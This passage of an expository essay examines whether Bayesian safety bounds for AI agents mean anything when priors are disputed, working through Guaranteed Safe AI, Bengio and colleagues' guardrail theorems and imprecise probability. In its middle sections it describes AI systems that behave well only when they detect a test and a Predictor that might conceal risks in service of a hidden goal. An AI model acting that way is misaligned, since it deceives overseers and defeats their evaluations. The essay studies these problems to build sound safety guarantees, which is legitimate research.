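# Can Probabilistic AI Safety Bounds Mean Anything When the Priors Are Disputed?

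## What a probabilistic safety guarantee is and where the prior enters

A probabilistic safety guarantee is a claim that the probability of a system causing a specified harm is below a stated limit. Engineers in other fields already use such claims. For civil airliners, the most familiar limit is one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini calculated in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

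Some AI researchers want to attach numbers of the same kind to AI systems. A Bayesian calculation of such a number has to start from a prior, the probabilities assigned to the competing hypotheses before taking the evidence into account. Informed people, including forecasters of AI risk, start from very different priors, so it is not obvious what can be concluded from the resulting number.

### World model, specification and verifier

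*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of approaches in which three components produce a quantitative safety guarantee for an AI system. The world model is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, detailed enough to work out the effects of a given output. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the system against the specification within the world model and issues a certificate that outsiders can audit. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system screens and synthesises DNA. The specification requires it to reject sequences that could help to make pathogens or toxic chemicals, the world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the system must verify for each sequence that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit.

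The definition sets two further conditions. The specification should encode the levels of risk that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect of the system that is relevant to the specification, and it should be conservative where it cannot be exact.

The argument for probabilistic safety guarantees is that testing alone proves too little. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's developer evaluated it for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. They see a more hopeful precedent in bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but engineers with a better theory brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

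The strongest form of guarantee is a formal proof that the system never violates the specification. A weaker form is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. The weakest is an estimate of such a bound that converges on the right value as the verifier gets more computing time. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check), and they want level 8 or above for a strong guarantee. An estimate that eventually converges, with no statement of how far off it is today, is at level 6 or 7. So the definition includes some guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues would not rely on for the most dangerous systems.

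Whatever its form, the guarantee holds relative to the world model. A proof that harm has probability zero establishes this only within the model. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the world model goes wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps has a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n of being safe in reality. If ε is 1 in 10,000 and n is 10,000, that lower bound is about 37%. Someone has to judge the value of ε because no theorem supplies it, so even the strongest kind of guarantee depends on a judgement of probability when it is applied to the real world.

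*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes quantitative risk bounds among its research priorities, with jet engines and nuclear reactors as the standard to match. It also states that the methods available at the time could not give strong assurance about how frontier systems would behave.

### Prior, likelihood, posterior

Engineers can write the world model for an aircraft controller by hand. For an AI system that deals with people, markets or ecosystems, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that a machine will often have to learn the model from data. The prior enters here because the remedy they discuss for overconfident learning is Bayesian.

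A theory here is one complete hypothesis about how the system and its surroundings behave, and it assigns a probability to harm. The prior gives each theory a weight. The likelihood of a theory is the probability that the theory gives to the evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the products so that they sum to one. The result is the posterior, which is the probability of each theory given the evidence. The predictive probability of harm is the average of the theories' harm probabilities, weighted by the posterior. Proposals for safe AI apply this method directly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. The paper calls for a posterior that favours theories which fit the data and are simple "in some meaningful sense", for example by having a short description. This preference for simplicity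 is a prior, and choosing it includes choosing how to measure simplicity.

Suppose an AI agent has completed 10,000 tasks without a harmful act. The probability we should assign to harm on its next task can depend greatly on the prior.

Suppose the tasks are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so tested and future tasks count alike. A theorem of Bruno de Finetti then lets us treat every task as a trial with the same unknown failure rate r. *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (Singpurwalla and Lai, 2020) applies this theorem to the certification of drugs, software and self-driving cars. Each value of r is a theory, under which the likelihood of a clean record is (1 − r)^10,000. Only the prior over r remains to be chosen.

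A uniform prior treats all failure rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Under this prior, the predictive probability of harm after n clean tasks is 1/(n + 2), a result due to Laplace. With n = 10,000, that is 1 in 10,002. Another standard choice for yes-or-no data is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), which *Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data* (2025) uses to monitor side effects. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on failure rates near 0 and 1, and it gives a probability of 1/(2n + 2), or 1 in 20,002.

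Someone else might be 90% sure that the agent is incapable of the harm and spread the other 10% uniformly over all possible rates. A clean record is certain if the rate is exactly zero, but has a probability of only 1 in 10,001 under the uniform part of the prior. Bayes' rule therefore weighs 0.9 against 0.1/10,001, which reduces the uniform part's share from one tenth to about 1 in 90,000. Harm is possible only within that share, where its probability on the next task is 1 in 10,002. Multiplying the two gives an overall probability of harm on the next task of about 1 in 900 million.

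| Prior on the failure rate | Harm on the next task | Harm at least once in the next 10,000 tasks | Harm on the next task, had one of the 10,000 been harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 in 10,002 | 50% | 1 in 5,001 |
| Jeffreys | 1 in 20,002 | 29% | 1 in 6,667 |
| 90% at zero, the rest uniform | 1 in 900 million | 1 in 180,000 | 1 in 5,001 |

The evidence is the same in every row. A regulator who requires fewer than one harmful act per million tasks would reject the agent based on either of the first two rows but approve it based on the last.

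### Why a clean record decides so little

The likelihood of a clean record over 10,000 tasks depends on the true failure rate. If that rate were 1 in 1,000, the likelihood would be about 1 in 22,000, so the record all but eliminates rates that high. At 1 in 10,000 the likelihood is 37%, at 1 in 100,000 it is 90%, at one in a million 99%, and at one in a billion practically 100%. Below about 1 in 100,000 the likelihood is nearly flat, so the record barely helps distinguish between the very small rates that safety claims are about. For example, it shifts the odds between one in a million and one in a billion by only one per cent, which leaves the posterior odds almost the same as the prior odds.

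Observed failures, by contrast, bring people with different priors closer to agreement. With ten harmful acts in 10,000 tasks, all three priors would give a predictive probability between 1.05 and 1.10 per thousand. A single harmful act rules out a rate of zero, so the optimist has the same figure as the holder of the uniform prior in the last column of the table.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same thing for safety-critical software long before anyone proposed guarantees for AI agents. They showed that, with a prior meant to express ignorance, a period of failure-free running gives only an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. Supporting a median time to failure of a billion hours therefore takes a billion hours of failure-free testing. With less testing, the assessor "must start with very strong a priori beliefs". In one of their examples, an assessor who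 wants to claim a median of a million hours after only a thousand hours of testing has to more or less believe that figure before testing starts.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) gives a medical example. A new contrast agent for X-ray imaging has been given to 167 patients without a serious reaction, while the old agent causes one in about 1.5 of every thousand patients. A uniform prior puts the next patient's risk at 1 in 169, about four times the risk with the old agent. Yet if the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. The high estimate comes almost entirely from the prior, which does not reflect what doctors know about contrast agents.

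It would help if one prior were plainly neutral. Statisticians have several candidates for the role. *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) points out that the usual three are all flat, only on different scales: Laplace's is flat in the rate itself, Jeffreys' in a trigonometric transformation of the rate, and a third, Haldane's, in the logarithm of the odds. Ignorance about a quantity on one scale is an opinion about it on another. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, came down in favour of the uniform prior for data with no events, but that is a position in a debate. (The name "Jeffreys prior" is itself a trap. Singpurwalla and Lai, like *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025), use it for a prior with lumps of probability on extreme values, which behaves much more like the last row of the table than the middle one.)

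The uniform and Jeffreys priors differ by a factor of two, which is too small a difference to change most safety decisions. The factor of 90,000 appears only when the prior puts a lump of probability at zero, so the dispute should be about whether anyone can justify that lump.

*Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) argues that a high probability of perfection is plausible for a very simple program that its makers have checked thoroughly, or where a formal proof excludes one specific kind of failure. It describes that probability as negligible for most large software products. An agent built on a large neural network looks more like the large products, unless a proven barrier around the agent would stop the harm in question. The paper also notes that the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system went into service with a defect that was certain to destroy the mission.

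Refusing the lump also has a drawback. A uniform prior gives zero probability to a harm rate of exactly zero, and, as *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) stresses, anything with zero prior probability also has zero posterior probability. Under that prior, no clean record, however long, can raise the probability that the agent will never cause harm above zero. Singpurwalla and Lai note that experimental scientists find this unacceptable, and that the remedy is to put a lump of prior probability on perfect success. People who include the lump and people who refuse it have therefore both taken a position on the zero rate before the first task, and a clean record cannot be used to determine which position was right.

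### What the number could be about

A certificate that puts the probability of harm per task below 1 in 1,000 could mean at least three things, and people who dispute it may have different meanings in mind.

A guarantee may be about the true frequency of harm, the proportion of tasks that would end badly if the agent kept working forever under the same conditions. Singpurwalla and Lai call such a tendency a "propensity", Karl Popper's word, and stress that nobody can observe it directly because every record is finite. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) try to bound this quantity, the probability of harm under the true but unknown theory.

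A guarantee may instead be about a rational degree of belief, as all three answers in the running example are. Each is the correct conclusion from its own prior, and a later accident would not show that anyone had miscalculated. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) states the safety of its system in these terms, relative to the posterior and not to the process that generates events. The paper acknowledges that the posterior can be mistaken because of a bad prior, too little data, or a set of theories that leaves out the true one.

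Finally, the certificate could describe the reliability of a method. A confidence bound is a rule for turning test results into an upper limit on r. Whatever the true rate, the rule for a 95% bound sets the limit too low in at most 5% of its uses. For 10,000 clean tasks, the limit is about 3 in 10,000, because at any higher rate a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. This calculation requires no prior, but the 95% describes the rule's reliability, not the probability that this particular agent meets the limit. Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian answer because it gives a probability for the event the assessor cares about.

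One of the three can be wrong while the others are right. If the agent's true rate is 1 in 5,000, a clean record of 10,000 tasks would still happen about once in seven attempts. The figure of 1 in 10,002 is then about half the true rate, and the optimist's figure is too low by a factor of 180,000. Both are wrong as claims about frequency but still correct as reports of belief. The confidence limit of 3 in 10,000 happens to hold, since the true rate is below it.

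### Disagreeing about weights and disagreeing about the list

In the running example, everyone accepted the same list of theories, one for each fixed failure rate, and disagreed only about the weights. Real disputes are often about which theories belong on the list. An image from the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues shows the difference. Each member of a committee of wise people holds a theory of the world, and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. A prior sets how many votes each member gets, so a theory that no member holds gets no votes. The paper's mathematical bounds therefore require the true theory to have a nonzero prior weight.

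Some systems have no fixed failure rate. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a self-driving car that covers a million miles without trouble until human drivers, now used to such cars, begin to drive more aggressively around them. They also mention an AI system that recognises the signs of a test and behaves well only while they are present.

The optimist could move one percentage point of prior probability, out of the ten on the uniform part, to the theory that the agent is harmless throughout testing but causes harm in one task out of ten once it is in use. A clean test record is certain under this theory, as it is under a zero failure rate, so 10,000 clean tasks don't make the theory any less probable relative to a zero failure rate. After those tasks, the probability of harm on the first real task would be about 1 in 900, instead of about 1 in 900 million. Someone who left this theory out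 of the prior would not arrive at the higher figure, however long the testing went on.

Leaving a theory out is mathematically the same as giving it a prior of zero, but in practice disagreements over which theories to include need different remedies from disagreements over their weights. People who agree on the list of theories but not on the weights can at least look for an experiment in which their theories predict different results. If the true theory is missing from the list, which statisticians call misspecification, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among the wrong theories, and the output looks no less certain.

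There are four positions on how to handle these difficulties. The first is that an assessor should choose a single prior, defend it openly, and present the guarantee as a statement about the resulting posterior. The second is that the assessor should keep every prior that the available knowledge allows, and report the lowest and highest probabilities of harm they yield. The third is that the assessor should do without a prior and certify only the method, based on how rarely it sets a limit that is too low. The fourth is that the number shouldn't be trusted at all, because the true theory may be one that nobody has considered. In that case, a bound computed inside the model, from one prior or many, would not measure the risk outside it.

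## The case for one prior: the guarantee as a statement about a posterior

Someone has to decide whether the agent with 10,000 clean tasks may start the next one. Suppose a completed task is worth $1 and a harmful act costs $1 million, so that using the agent pays if the probability of harm is below 1 in a million. An assessor who reports a single probability settles the decision, whether the figure is 1 in 900 million, which favors using the agent, or 1 in 10,002, which favors stopping it. If an assessor reports only that the probability lies between those figures, the range includes the 1-in-a-million limit, and someone still has to supply a rule for getting from the range to a decision.

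The need for a single risk estimate is more pressing for a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI system proposes before the system carries it out. A guardrail compares the estimated risk with a threshold, perhaps thousands of times a day, with nobody available to discuss a range of estimates.

### What coherence requires

The oldest argument for a single set of probabilities is about betting. Suppose an assessor puts the probability of a serious accident this year at 3% and the probability of no accident at 98%, and will buy or sell bets at those prices. A bookmaker sells the assessor two bets: one for 3 cents that pays $1 if there is an accident, and one for 98 cents that pays $1 if there is none. The assessor pays $1.01 and collects $1 either way. If the two figures had added up to 99%, the bookmaker would have bought both bets from the assessor for 99 cents and collected $1.

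The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the argument to Frank Ramsey and de Finetti. If betting prices violate the axioms of probability, some combination of bets at those prices guarantees that one side loses. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that prices obeying the axioms never allow this. De Finetti called such prices coherent. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) explains that David Lewis extended the argument to show that a coherent person also plans to update by conditioning on the evidence, as Bayes' rule does.

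A person can decline to bet, but a more serious weakness here is that the argument assumes the same price for buying and selling a bet. Someone who will buy the accident bet only at 1 cent or less, and sell it only at 5 cents or more, also avoids a sure loss. So the theorem shows how single probabilities must fit together, but it assumes that people should have single probabilities.

Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities, the numbers that measure how much a person values each outcome, from preferences alone, without using prices. *On rereading Savage* (2021) places his theorem between two older results. Ramsey and de Finetti had derived probabilities by taking the value of money as given, while John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had derived utilities by taking probabilities as given. Savage assumed that a person can rank any two courses of action and that the rankings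 follow a few rules. One of these is the sure-thing principle: if two plans turn out the same whenever the power stays on, the choice between them must depend only on what happens in a power cut. A person whose rankings follow all the rules chooses as if maximising expected utility under a probability measure, and *Savage's subjective expected utility model* adds that this measure is unique. Such a person therefore already has a single prior, even if they have never written it down.

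Philosophers disagree about how much this proves. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* calls theorems of this type the most compelling arguments for maximising expected utility, while Meacham and Weisberg argue that the theorems can neither define degrees of belief nor justify the rule. The most important assumption here is that a person can rank any two options, which people who want to keep several priors reject.

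### Defending a particular prior

Even if the theorems prove all that their supporters hope, they don't determine which prior to hold. All three priors in the running example are coherent, so advocates of a single prior have to defend the one they use. In some fields they can appeal to similar cases. A radiologist, for example, can base a prior for a new contrast agent on roughly how risky earlier ones were. An AI system that reasons about the whole world has no such set of comparable cases, so the defence has to rest on general properties of the prior.

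In their 2026 paper on honest prediction, Bengio and colleagues attempt such a defence. The paper comes largely from LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI. The theories in the paper are causal models, programs that specify how each variable depends on others. Bengio and colleagues propose a prior that gives some weight to every model in the class and favours those with short descriptions. Giving every model some weight is meant to ensure that the true model is included. They argue that the class would include every known scientific model because, according to the Church–Turing thesis, a program can carry out any mechanical calculation.

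The paper also calls the prior neutral, meaning that a model gains or loses weight only through how well it explains a fixed dataset, not through what would happen if somebody acted on the resulting predictions. This rules out a prior that someone has skewed towards an outcome they want, but two neutral priors can still give the same theory very different weights. In the simplest prior based on description length, each extra bit halves a theory's weight. If two people use this prior but write their theories in different programming languages, their weights for a theory will differ by a factor of about a thousand when one language needs ten more bits than the other to express it.

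### Safety relative to the posterior

The 2026 paper proposes a system with a Predictor and a guardrail. The Predictor is a neural network trained to approximate the posterior. The guardrail withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the estimated odds of a specified harm too much. Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. The main theorem addresses the worry that the Predictor might still develop something like a hidden goal during training, and understate risks in a coordinated way that serves that goal.

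In the theorem, the Predictor is "dangerous" if answering questions from behind its guardrail, rather than declining every question, multiplies the odds of harm by more than a factor that the designers have set. The exact posterior gives the odds in both cases.

At every step of training, the probability of having a dangerous Predictor is then at most the product of two quantities. Both are defined by sorting Predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when Predictors are randomly initialised. The second is the largest factor by which training can increase the dangerous share within a band. If the first were one in a billion and the second were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

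The proof takes a few lines once we grant that such a factor exists, so the main question is whether the two quantities are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, the guardrail of a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given error of this kind, and the errors were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000. They stress that this is an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. The caution is necessary because one mistaken belief about what distresses people could produce thousands of these errors together. In an appendix, they acknowledge that dangerous Predictors can stop being rare if the training loss barely penalises the harmful errors. Nobody can calculate either quantity in practice. A search for dangerous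 Predictors could refute the claim that they are rare, but could not establish it.

The paper also assumes that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total risk within the designers' limit. Checking each prediction separately doesn't guarantee this, because many small, acceptable increases in risk can add up. With this assumption and an accurate Predictor, the system becomes safe as computing power grows without limit, and the argument needs no claim about what training does along the way. The paper offers this as a fallback for readers who doubt the main theorem.

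The posterior is both the target of training and the standard for judging the result, so the theorem does not protect against errors in the posterior. The paper excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, as well as cases where someone engineers the prior or the data so that the posterior leads to harm. It also leaves open whether the posterior captures the hazards that matter.

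This is less than most people mean by "safe", but the restriction serves to distinguish a system that conceals a risk it has learned about from one that never had the data to learn about it, because the two need different remedies. People with different priors could all accept that training had avoided concealment and still disagree about which posterior the system should approximate.

### Bounding harm under the true theory

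*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* has a more ambitious aim, which is to bound the probability of harm under the true theory. Averaging over the posterior cannot do this. In the committee of wise people, the member with the right theory may be the only one who expects harm, and the others would outvote them. If all the members are equally credible, the safe course is to use the highest prediction of harm, since it can't be lower than the right member's. Bengio and colleagues extend this reasoning to theories that are not equally credible.

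The first case is independent data, where every observation comes from the same distribution and earlier observations don't affect later ones. The list of theories may be infinite but must be countable, no two theories may predict exactly the same distribution, and the true theory must have a prior probability above zero. The posterior probability of the true theory then tends to 1, so after enough observations it stays higher than that of any other theory.

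The bound is the probability of harm that one chosen theory gives for the proposed action. The chosen theory is the one with the largest product of this probability and its posterior weight. Once the true theory has the largest posterior weight, another theory can match or exceed its product only by giving a probability of harm that is at least as high. The bound is therefore at least as high as the true probability of harm.

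The theorem doesn't give the amount of data this takes, which depends only mildly on the prior. Each observation shifts the logarithm of the odds between the truth and a rival by the same average amount, whatever the prior. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and the leading rival theory puts it at 1 in 10,000. If the prior odds are a million to one against the true rate, the two typically reach even odds after about 10,000 tasks. If they are a billion to one, it takes about 15,000. Making the prior odds a thousand times worse therefore increases the testing needed by only about half, which is the most favourable result for anyone who wants to use a single prior.

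The result requires the true theory to be on the list. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a list with only two theories, that the coin favours heads and that it favours tails by the same amount. The posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other.

### When the data are not independent

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions change what it sees next and people adapt to it. The true hypothesis may therefore never dominate the posterior, but the 2024 paper shows that it is unlikely to lose much of its prior weight.

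The proof uses W, which is 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true theory. Suppose a coin is fair, the only rival theory is that it always lands heads, and each theory has a prior of 1/2. W starts at 2. If the coin lands heads, the posterior probability of the true theory falls to 1/3 and W rises to 3. If it lands tails, the rival is refuted and W falls to 1. The two results are equally likely, so the average value of W after the flip is 2, the same as its starting value.

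The same is true in general. Bayes' rule divides W by the probability that the truth gives to the observation, and averaging over observations multiplies by that same probability, so the two cancel. W therefore never increases on average, which makes it a supermartingale. An inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 limits the chance that such a quantity ever grows large. For example, a gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games, without borrowing, has at most a 1% chance of ever holding $100. Likewise, for any small probability δ we choose, the chance that W ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the truth never falls below δ times its prior, however long the system runs.

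Nobody can improve on this limit in general. Suppose the first observation is certain to be a 1 under a rival theory but has probability δ under the true one. With probability δ, a 1 appears, and the true theory, if its prior was small, drops to about δ times that prior. If the two theories agree about everything afterwards, later data cannot restore it.

We can now get a first harm bound by taking the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability, as before, and dividing it by δ times the prior of the true theory. This bound is usually too large to be useful. With δ at 1% and a prior of one in a million, it is 100 million times the product. If the product comes from a theory with a posterior of 1% that gives harm a probability of 1 in 1,000, the bound is 1,000, but no probability can exceed 1.

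The better bound discards theories that are too improbable to take seriously and then goes by the most alarming of those that remain. Rank the theories by posterior weight. Keep a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. Here is an invented example with four theories:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Share of the combined weight down to this row | Probability of harm |
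|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100% | 1 in 10,000 |
| B | 30% | 33% | 1 in 1,000 |
| C | 9% | 9.1% | 2% |
| D | 1% | 1% | 50% |

The posterior average is about 0.7%. With α at 5%, the plausible set contains A, B and C, and the bound is 2%. Lowering α to 0.5% adds D to the set and raises the bound to 50%.

The combined weight can never exceed 1, so every theory with a posterior of at least α gets into the set. We already know that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory always stays above δ times its prior. If α is smaller than δ times that prior, then with at least the same probability the true theory is always in the set. The highest probability of harm given by any theory in the set is then at least as high as the true theory's, so the bound holds for every action the guardrail checks.

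### The dispute about α

The guarantee now depends on the size of α. If the truth has a prior weight of one in a million and δ is 1%, α must be below 1 in 100 million. For a critic who gives the truth a prior weight of one in a billion, α must be below 1 in 100 billion, a thousand times smaller.

Nobody knows which theory is true, so nobody can know the true theory's prior weight. Whoever chooses α is in effect betting that the true theory is not too far down the list. The last column below shows what the theorem still guarantees if a developer chooses 1 in 100 million.

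| Prior weight of the truth | α needed for 99% | Guaranteed probability that the bound holds, with α at 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | below 1 in a million | 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | below 1 in 100 million | 99% |
| 1 in 10 million | below 1 in a billion | 90% |
| 1 in a billion | below 1 in 100 billion | none |

In the last row, the developer's guarantee is empty from the critic's point of view. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post about the theorem, raises a related objection. Confirming that the truth is on the list with positive weight requires confirming that the system's world model is adequate, which is the safety problem the bound was supposed to solve.

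The running example shows when the choice of α matters. Suppose the optimist puts 90% on a failure rate of zero and spreads the other 10% evenly over 100,000 possible rates (1 in 100,000, 2 in 100,000 and so on up to 1), so that each has a prior weight of one in a million. After 10,000 clean tasks, the posterior average is still about 1 in 900 million. But with α just under 1 in 100 million, the plausible set includes every rate up to 47 in 100,000, so the bound is about 1 in 2,100. Someone who spreads the whole prior evenly over the 100,000 rates and chooses α by the same rule gets a bound of about 1 in 720. The 90% on zero therefore changes the average by a factor of 90,000 but the bound by a factor of about three.

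A smaller α also does little harm here. If the optimist accepts the critic's α of 1 in 100 billion, which is a thousand times lower than the optimist's own, the set grows to include failure rates up to 116 in 100,000, and the bound rises by a factor of two and a half, to about 1 in 860. The increase is small because clean tasks make high failure rates improbable so quickly that lowering the cutoff adds only a few of them back to the set.

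Suppose the earlier theory, that the agent is harmless only in tests and causes harm in one task out of ten afterwards, has a prior weight of one in a billion, which clean tests leave almost unchanged. The developer's cutoff excludes this theory, which gives a bound of 1 in 2,100 for the first task in real use. The critic's cutoff includes it, which gives a bound of 1 in 10. The dispute about the prior thus becomes a dispute about α, and it is worst for theories whose weight the available evidence can barely change.

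The weights in these examples are also generous. Under the simplest description-length prior, a theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down, or about 125 characters of text, has a prior weight of roughly 1 in 10^301. If that theory is the truth, a 99% guarantee needs an α of less than about 1 in 10^303, a cutoff that excludes very little. A theory that matches the truth up to today and then predicts disaster from the next action might take another 100 bits, making it about 10^30 times less probable than the truth. If the truth dominates the posterior, this theory is still in the plausible set by an enormous margin, so the guardrail has to treat the next action as a disaster. A broad prior makes it more credible that the truth is on the list, but it also adds theories like this one.

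### What remains unsolved

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among six open problems. Some simple theories that fit any amount of data may predict harm from harmless actions, and nobody has yet put a limit on how much this would hamper an agent. In the paper's small simulation, a very low α made the guardrail reject almost everything. A possible remedy is to have the agent learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

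Several of the other difficulties are computational. Exact posteriors over theories of the world cannot feasibly be computed, so a neural network would have to learn to approximate them. The guardrail would also need a fast way to find the most alarming plausible theory each time the agent proposed an action. A complete theory of the world is too large for either task, so the paper suggests bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong before a risky decision. If such bounds exist, they might also remove the need for a prior that gives weight to one theory that is right about everything, which would change the dispute about priors more than any choice of α could.

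Someone also has to define harm. The theorems treat it as an event that either happens or doesn't, with a probability under every theory, but people state safety rules in ordinary language. The paper suggests keeping a probability distribution over the possible formal readings of a rule, so that the rule's ambiguity becomes part of the uncertainty.

The last difficulty is error in the approximation itself. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio is hopeful about reducing this error, because with more computing power the estimates can converge on the true posterior without endless new data. Better hardware could therefore tighten the bounds. But at any given moment the guardrail has only an imperfect estimate, and the agent it checks may learn to find cases where that estimate is too low.

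## The case for a set of priors: the guarantee as an interval

Bengio and colleagues' guardrail already departs from the single prior in one respect, since it uses the most alarming plausible theory instead of the posterior average. Others drop the single prior altogether. They want the assessor to keep every prior consistent with the available knowledge, calculate the probability of harm under each, and report the lowest and highest results.

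The philosopher Isaac Levi has defended this view since the 1970s. The statistician Peter Walley gave it its fullest mathematical treatment in a 1991 book, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* suggests that much of the later philosophical work is footnotes to Walley.

### What a single number claims to know

Levi objects that adopting a single prior means claiming knowledge nobody has. People sometimes decline to name a probability because they haven't thought hard enough or are unsure what they believe. But they may also have thought clearly about the evidence and concluded that any exact number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". The philosopher James Joyce calls imprecise degrees of belief "the proper response to unspecific evidence", a line that Elga quotes in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* while arguing for the opposite view.

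Joyce separates the balance of the evidence from its weight, meaning how much of it there is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates this with two coins. One is known to be fair and has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, while nothing is known about the other. A person with a single prior will probably give heads a probability of 50% in both cases, although only the first figure is based on evidence. A set of priors gives heads a probability of 50% for the first coin and the whole range from 0% to 100% for the second.

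Defenders of single priors reply that the difference between the coins appears when new evidence arrives. One more toss would hardly change the probability for the first coin but would change it a lot for the second. This reply doesn't cover cases where two people hold the same probability distribution but only one of them has tested anything. In the running example, an assessor who starts from a uniform prior and watches 10,000 clean tasks ends up with a distribution over the possible failure rates. A colleague who has never seen the agent at work could adopt the same distribution as a prior. Both would then put the probability of harm on the next task at 1 in 10,002, and both would respond identically to any later evidence.

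Savage's theorem yields a single prior only by assuming that a person can rank any two options. The philosopher Mark Kaplan rejects this assumption by distinguishing indifference from indecision. An extra dollar of value from one of two agents would settle the choice for a regulator who is indifferent between them, but might not for one who is undecided. We can still apply Savage's theorem to an undecided person by filling in the missing rankings in every way the theorem's rules allow. Each completed ranking yields a prior, and the set of these priors represents what the person has and has not decided.

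A set of probabilities can also arise when every individual judgement is exact. Suppose an agent proposes a harmful action in 1% of tasks and its guardrail fails in 1% of tasks. If the two are independent, harm gets through in 1 task in 10,000. If the guardrail fails on exactly the tasks where the agent proposes harm, harm gets through in 1 task in 100, and if it never fails on those tasks, harm never gets through. An assessor who knows the two percentages but not how they are connected knows only that the probability of harm lies between 0 and 1%. Choosing a single number within that range requires an assumption about the connection.

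### A bound that all sides can accept

In a safety dispute, the most useful argument for a set of priors is that averaging the disputants' priors can produce a belief that none of them holds. Suppose, adapting an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that two engineers agree that two safeguards fail independently. One engineer gives each safeguard a 1/3 chance of failing, and the other gives each a 2/3 chance. The average is 1/2 for each safeguard, so if the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 25%. But the engineers' own figures for a double failure, 1/9 and 4/9, average to 5/18, or about 28%. The averaged prior therefore treats the two failures as linked, which both engineers reject.

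A set of priors represents the disagreement without resolving it. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any prior in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. The upper probability of harm therefore equals 1 minus the lower probability of no harm. When evidence arrives, the assessor discards any prior that gave it a probability of zero and updates each of the others by Bayes' rule. The lowest and highest updated probabilities of the event are the endpoints of the new interval.

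If the set contains only the three priors we began with (uniform, Jeffreys and 90% at zero), then after 10,000 clean tasks the probability of harm on the next task is between 1 in 900 million and 1 in 10,002. Holders of all three priors can accept that it is at most 1 in 10,002 without adopting another's prior or even finding it reasonable. Levi also includes averages of the priors in the set, on the grounds that they are possible ways to resolve the conflict. Including them leaves the interval unchanged because an average always lies within the range of the things averaged.

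The interval doesn't show where within it the truth is likely to be, and its midpoint has no special standing. Updating each prior separately also ignores how well each one predicted the evidence, so a prior that made the clean record very improbable still has as much influence on the interval as one that made it nearly certain. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed in 1982 that each probability function should carry a rating of its reliability, so that a decision-maker could ignore those rated below some threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they say little about where the ratings would come from.

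Keeping every possible prior avoids favouring anyone, but it prevents the assessor from learning anything from a clean record. The set of all priors is neutral on every scale, whereas a single prior that is flat on one scale favours some values on another. But the set includes one prior that puts all its probability on the agent never causing harm and another that puts it all on the agent causing harm in 99.9% of tasks. No amount of clean testing changes either of them, so the interval stays at 0 to 1, which is vacuous. To learn anything, the assessor has to leave some priors out, and statisticians have developed several ways of doing so.

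### Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model

*The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) introduces Walley's method with a closed bag of coloured marbles. Six draws give blue, green, blue, blue, green and red, and the problem is to find the probability of red on a future draw.

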